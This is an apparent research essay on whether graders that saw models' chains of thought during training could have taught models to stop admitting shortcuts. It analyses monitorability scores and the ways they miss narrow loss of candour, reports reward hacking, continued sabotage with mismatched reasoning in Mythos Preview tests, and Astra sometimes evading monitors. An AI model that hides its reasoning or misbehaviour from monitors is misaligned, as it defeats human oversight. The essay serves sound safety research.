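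Many habits will fall between the two extremes. The planted behaviour in Zhang's experiment reached 13% to 30% on unfamiliar tasks, against 40% to 98% on familiar ones. If it started at 0.2% on both, its log-odds rose between two fifths and nine tenths as much on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. So $c$ can be fairly high even when the spread looks modest in percentage points.

In Zhang's experiment, the model learned to consult an outside tool for answers, and this habit carried over only in part. But the tool's replies during training could give the model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that persisted after training even when the model did not call the tool.

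### Computer use, office tasks and STEM

Computer use is probably the easiest of Anthropic's three affected areas for a model to recognise, because few other tasks are done through a graphical interface. A habit learned in computer use could stay confined to it, especially if other agentic work, such as programming from a command line, rewards the model for writing out its plans.

Office tasks have vaguer boundaries, since drafting a report or checking a budget resembles much of what people ask an assistant to do. Silence learned in those environments would probably extend to similar ordinary requests. Silence learned in the small set of STEM tasks may or may not have spread. If those tasks looked like the clean STEM tasks in the same run, the model could not have told them apart, and the clean ones should have diluted or opposed the effect. If they had a recognisable format, the clean tasks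 may have provided the kind of contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe, and silence could have become tied to that format.

The variety of the affected areas makes spread more likely. Suppose the same total pressure falls equally on three areas, which share $k$ features with one another and with the clean tasks, and each have $m$ of their own. All of the pressure acts on the shared features, but only a third of it acts on each area's own features. The fraction carried over to clean tasks becomes

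$$c = \frac{k}{k + m/3}$$

With equal numbers of shared and distinctive features, $c$ rises from 0.5 for one area to 0.75 for three. Anthropic's areas were not equal in size, and graders in different areas may have penalized different things in the reasoning, which would weaken the combined effect on the shared features. Still, an error spread across dissimilar environments is more worrying than one of the same size in a single environment.

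If the exposure changed Mythos Preview's reasoning at all, the change was most likely larger in computer use and office tasks than elsewhere. The existing experiments don't show how much larger, because they differ in the habit, the model and the similarity of the tasks, and none limited training pressure on reasoning to a small share of a varied reinforcement learning run.

Anthropic could test whether the habit spreads by training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint on the same mixture of tasks. The only difference would be whether the graders in the office environments could see the copy's reasoning. Researchers would compare how often each copy fails to mention a shortcut, using tasks that separate the work itself from its usual cues, such as the format of the instructions and the layout of the files. The table shows how the copy whose reasoning was visible should differ from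 the other under each hypothesis.

| Test task | One shared habit | Habit tied to office work itself | Habit tied to the environment's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work in the usual format | More silent | More silent | More silent |
| Office work in an unfamiliar format | More silent | More silent | No change |
| Programming in the office format | More silent | No change | More silent |
| Programming in its own format | More silent | No change | No change |

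Such a test would also give a value for $c$. Suppose the copy without exposure leaves 11% of its hacks unmentioned in both kinds of work, while the exposed copy leaves 31% unmentioned in office work and 16% in programming. In log-odds, the change in programming is about a third of the change in office work, so $c$ is about one third. With the invented penalty of 0.2 and benefit of 0.01 from the earlier toy case, the model would learn to leave hacks unmentioned in affected tasks if those tasks made up more than about 1.6% of training episodes, but in clean tasks only if they made up more than about 13%. At a share of 8%, it would stop mentioning its hacks in office work but still mention them in programming.

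The model in this test should be closely related to the one in question, since EleutherAI's results suggest that model families differ in how far habits spread. A useful follow-up would be to fine-tune a fresh model on the exposed copy's transcripts and repeat the four comparisons. A habit that was conditional in the first model might become general in the second if training on the transcripts spread it to tasks where no grader had seen the reasoning.

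## Whether existing measurements could detect the change

OpenAI's case that its accident did no harm rests partly on a monitorability score that stayed fairly constant while the faulty grader was in use. This is reassuring only if a less candid model would have scored lower.

### How OpenAI's score works

The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. It measures how well a monitor can tell what a model did by reading its chain of thought. Researchers check the monitor's verdicts using three kinds of evaluation, which give them another way to determine what the model did.

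An intervention evaluation gives the model the same problem with and without an addition, such as a hint that the answer is D. If the model chooses D more often with the hint, the hint must have influenced some of its answers, and the monitor should find signs of this in the reasoning. A process evaluation uses mathematics and physics problems that have hard-to-guess answers and only a few known solutions. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of those solutions, so the monitor should be able to find that solution in the reasoning. In an outcome-property evaluation, the output shows whether the model misbehaved. For example, if the tests pass on an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated.

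The basic score is

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly passes over. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't depend on how often the model misbehaves, so researchers can compare two stages of training even if the model cheats more in one of them.

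Intervention evaluations need a different TPR, because the model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Let $p_1$ be how often it gives that answer with the hint and $p_0$ how often without. The difference $p_1 - p_0$ is the hint's total effect, and at least a fraction

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the hinted answers must be due to the hint. The monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags at least that fraction:

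$$\text{TPR}_{\text{mc}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{share of hinted answers flagged}}{R}\right)$$

Guan and colleagues multiply this by the geometric mean of the true negative rates with and without the hint.

If the hint has no effect, or makes the answer less common, there may be no influence for the monitor to find, and $R$ is zero or negative. Guan and colleagues therefore leave such problems out, but they estimate the effect from only 30 attempts with the hint and 30 without, so about half of the problems with no real effect appear to have a positive one. The monitor is then penalized for missing an influence that doesn't exist. In a test of whether models deliberately underperform, this made monitorability seem to drop late in a training run. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues traced the apparent drop to noise. They now use 18 of each 30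 attempts to decide whether to include a problem and the other 12 to score it.

Under the new filter, a behaviour that never occurs without the intervention must still occur in at least four of the 18 attempts with it. OpenAI also doesn't report intervention results if fewer than 10% of the problems show a positive effect, or other kinds of results if there are fewer than three positive cases. These rules make the score more reliable, but they limit it to behaviour that researchers can produce often.

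### What a constant score can hide

The sensitivity term can also stay constant while the monitor gets worse. In an example from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a model guesses among four options without a hint. With a hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. It therefore gives the hinted answer 85% of the time, up from 25% without the hint, so $R$ is (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85, or 71%. The hint caused 94% of the hinted answers (0.80/0.85), but researchers couldn't know this from the two rates. A monitor that flagged exactly the answers the hint caused would get full marks. If the model's reasoning became vaguer and the monitor flagged only 71% of the hinted answers, it would miss a quarter of the influenced ones and still get full marks.

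Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that this sensitivity term is an upper limit on how often the monitor detects behaviour that the intervention caused. They also derived a lower limit:

$$\max\left(0, \frac{\text{share flagged} + R - 1}{R}\right)$$

In the example, a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers could be catching anywhere from 58% to 100% of the influenced ones. The two limits can move in opposite directions. When Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to explain itself better, the upper limit on its score for one task rose by 12.5 points and the lower limit fell by 6.2. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by choosing tasks on which the behaviour almost never occurs without the intervention, because the two limits are then nearly equal.

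Guan and colleagues also tested whether their evaluations would detect deliberate damage. They trained models the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, on a broad mix of tasks. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its overall score fell sharply, mainly because its reasoning became much shorter. They penalized another model for mentioning any of three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell in only one of 13 evaluations, the impossible programming tasks, and only slightly.

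The researchers suspect that the effect was small because the three topics seldom came up in training. They suggest that narrow accidental pressure may not make a model secretive in general. An average can easily hide narrow damage, since a fall of 0.2 in one of 13 equally weighted evaluations lowers their average by only 0.015. The researchers could see the fall because one evaluation happened to cover a topic they had penalised.

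The score also tends to rise when models write longer reasoning. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, it mostly followed the length of the reasoning. A model's score could therefore stay steady if it was learning to admit less while writing more.

A large, general loss of monitorability would be harder to miss. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's standard evaluations detected this decline, according to a passage of the card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. A constant score for GPT-5.4 Thinking is therefore evidence against a change on that scale. It is much weaker evidence against Shlegeris's scenario, in which the model stops making a rare admission about its goals. The evaluations test whether a monitor can recognise particular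 behaviour in set tasks, so losing a remark that the model made once in a thousand episodes of ordinary work might not affect any of them.

### How many traces it takes

Researchers could look for the remark directly. Suppose it occurs in 0.1% of traces before training and 0.01% afterwards. A sample of 10,000 traces from each stage would contain about ten examples before and one after. If the rates were equal, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time.

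With 500 traces from each stage, researchers would expect 0.5 examples before and 0.05 after. They would find none in the earlier sample 61% of the time ($0.999^{500}$) and none in the later sample 95% of the time. In 58% of such studies, both samples would be empty, and the admission would seem never to have existed. Smaller changes take much larger samples:

| Frequency before | Frequency after | Traces needed from each stage |
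|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

These numbers give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The drop to 0.04% comes from the earlier calculation for 150,000 affected episodes, which used an invented step size.

Reading 30,000 long traces by hand is impractical, so a language model would have to search them, and it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one trace in a thousand, the counts in the first example would be about 20 and 11 instead of 10 and 1. People could correct these counts by reading the 31 flagged traces. Missed cases are harder to correct, but researchers can estimate how many there are by testing the search on known examples. Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor in a similar way, and it reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward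 hacks. One hack it missed was a wrong answer stated so confidently that a grader accepted it.

A large training run produces millions of transcripts, so sample size should not be the main obstacle for a laboratory that keeps them. Deciding what to search for is harder. A laboratory can count admissions of shortcuts because it already knows that models make them, but it might not think to count a kind of remark it has never noticed.

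### When the grader's own inconsistency hides the effect

OpenAI's comparison of graders with and without access to the reasoning could also miss a small effect. For example, it could do so if wording caused 3% disagreement and seeing the reasoning caused 1%, the figures Shlegeris assumed.

Suppose that the graders mark 10,000 attempts as pass or fail. Rewording their instructions changes 300 marks, and seeing the reasoning changes another 100, for a total of 400. Rewording alone might change anywhere from 200 to 400 marks, depending on which two wordings are compared, so a total of 400 would look ordinary. Grading more attempts would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of wording.

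The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If rewording turns passes into fails about as often as fails into passes, its 300 changes mostly cancel, typically leaving a net difference of about 17. If seeing the reasoning only turns passes into fails, its 100 changes leave a net difference of 100. One wording may be stricter than another, so Redwood Research proposes averaging over several wordings, both for graders that see the reasoning and for graders that don't.

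Even the net difference would not reveal a grader that reacts only to a rare admission. If the admission occurs in 0.1% of attempts, it changes at most ten marks in 10,000, fewer than the 17 or so changes left over from rewording. Researchers would do better to select the attempts that contain an admission and have them graded with and without the reasoning, because the grader might change every mark among those ten.

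### Finding the fault before it matters

A laboratory that can't rule out an effect on the model can still look for faulty graders. The simplest method is to sample training episodes at random and read exactly what the grader received. If a fraction $p$ of episodes exposed the model's reasoning to the grader, a check of $n$ episodes misses the fault with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Share exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes miss it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
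|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% (Opus 4.6, earlier error) | 99% | 30,000 |

Redwood Research argues that such a check would probably have caught Anthropic's larger error if someone had told the inspector to look for exposed reasoning. As an outsider to Anthropic, it guesses that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

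Simple random sampling also wastes effort if the fault is confined to particular environments. Reading the same small number of episodes from every environment, whatever its size, could find a fault that affects one episode in ten thousand overall. It would still miss an error that appears only late in the run, so Redwood Research suggests aiming some checks at especially influential parts of training, such as the end.

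A swap test can cover far more episodes. A program takes a finished attempt, changes only the chain of thought and sends both versions to the grader. If the grader is ordinary code that always gives the same score to the same input, one changed score shows that the reasoning affected the reward. A language model may score the same attempt differently each time, so the program must compare the swap's effect with that variation. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting an average effect of 0.01 takes about 400 pairs.

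The replacement text in a swap test should add and remove the kinds of statement that developers want to protect, such as admissions of cheating, because a grader that ignores small changes of phrasing may still react to these. A swap test can also miss exposure that has no effect on the reward, as when a program receives the reasoning but only checks a number in the answer. Developers can find such exposure by reading the grader's input, but they need the swap test to see whether access to the reasoning changed the reward. Neither method shows whether the model has already learned from the fault.

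### Comparing Mythos Preview with its predecessors

A striking difference between models in one set of tests may look like evidence of damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the tests, in which outside evaluators gave models the role of an AI research agent. Some transcripts already contained small actions that compromised safety research, and the evaluators recorded whether the model continued the sabotage. They then checked whether its output matched its reasoning.

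| Model | Continued the sabotage | Mismatch between reasoning and output, among those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 12% | 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |

The card gives only one mismatch figure for Mythos Preview. The table lists it under the early version, because the testers' results come from that version unless the card says otherwise. If that is right, Mythos Preview both continued the sabotage and gave a mismatched account in about 8% of all these tests, compared with 0.15% for Opus 4.6 and 0.3% for Sonnet 4.6. The Opus and Sonnet figures may rest on very few cases, since a 5% mismatch rate among the sabotage cases could mean one mismatch in about 20.

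Like the test for secret side tasks, this one has no clean baseline, because all three models trained with the same error. If exposing the reasoning were enough to cause frequent mismatches on this test, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have shown them too. But a more capable model may have learned more from the same training pressure, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the error caused the mismatches.

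The mismatch may not be the kind of change to expect from grading the reasoning. The evaluators found outputs that were unfaithful to the model's reasoning, which they took as a sign of covert behaviour. If the reasoning described the sabotage and the output concealed it, a monitor reading the reasoning could still have caught it. Reasoning pressure is worrying because it could remove that description from the reasoning, which might make the reasoning and output agree more often. According to the same system card, Mythos Preview's reasoning generally predicts its behaviour, even more so than that of earlier models.

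The tests were also artificial. The evaluators had put the sabotage into the transcript, and no version of Mythos Preview compromised research when they hadn't put it there. Anthropic considers the susceptibility a fairly narrow weakness. But the models could often recognise the tests as tests when asked, so their good behaviour in the other scenarios is also hard to interpret.

### Whether models can hide their reasoning when told to

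Some researchers measure controllability, a model's ability to change what it writes in its chain of thought when instructed to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that 13 models, given tasks with an added instruction about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters, complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but continued to fail.

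Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced that control. In one open model, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI concluded that models probably could not deliberately change their reasoning to evade a monitor.

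These scores are weak evidence about the effects of accidental grading, because training can make an admission less likely without any deliberate control by the model. Reward made the word "goblin" more common in the same way, though nobody intended it. OpenAI warns that low controllability does not guarantee high monitorability, since direct pressure on the reasoning could still make it harder to monitor.

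An overall controllability score can also combine largely unrelated abilities. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, compared twelve models on eight kinds of instruction. Models that were good at adding text to their reasoning were usually good at changing its style, but tended to be slightly worse at leaving things out. The ability to leave things out was often associated with lower monitorability, and the other abilities more often with higher. Part of the low compliance came from the stock phrases models use to begin their reasoning. Once past that opening, they could follow some instructions much more often, so a low score doesn't always mean that a model lacks the ability.

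Since March, control has also improved sharply in at least one leading model. The news site Forkast reports that compliance rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra when both reasoned at similar length. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, but found no sign of hidden messages in innocuous text. Forkast attributes the loss of legibility to a new design that does more of the model's computation internally. Whatever the cause, low controllability is no longer a safe assumption for new models, and a change this large between generations could easily hide the effect of a small grading accident.

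### Planting a rare statement and counting it

A decisive experiment could train two copies of one checkpoint, as in the proposed test for spread between tasks, and show graders the reasoning of only one copy. The share and number of affected episodes would match those in the accident. Before making the copies, researchers would give the checkpoint a harmless preference, such as for one of two equally good file formats, and train it to mention this preference in about 0.1% of its traces.

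Because the researchers would know what to look for, they could count the mentions with a simple search. In 50,000 traces, they would expect about 50 mentions. If exposure cut the rate to 0.04%, the exposed copy would produce about 20, a difference too large to be explained by sampling chance. If both copies produced about 50, the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about a third. Both runs would again need several random seeds.

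The researchers would also check which file format each copy chose. If the exposed copy kept choosing the same format but stopped mentioning the preference, training would have hidden the preference without removing it. This would be a harmless version of what Shlegeris fears, which is that training could stop a model from admitting to power-seeking goals without removing those goals.

The real grader might neither reward nor penalize statements about file formats, so the exposed run should also include a planted statement that the grader is likely to mark down, such as an admission of skipping an optional check. If only that statement became rarer, the grader's scoring of it would be the likely cause. If it and the file-format statement became equally rare in the exposed run but not in the other run, exposure might be making the model terser in general.

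A third run, with a grader that always penalises the planted admission, would show whether the experiment can detect suppression. If the admission survived under that grader too, its survival under the real grader would prove little. If it disappeared under the strict grader but stayed at its original rate under the real one, that would be much stronger evidence than a constant monitorability score that the accident did no harm of this kind. OpenAI has already repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to check that score, so a repeat run is feasible for at least some commercial models.
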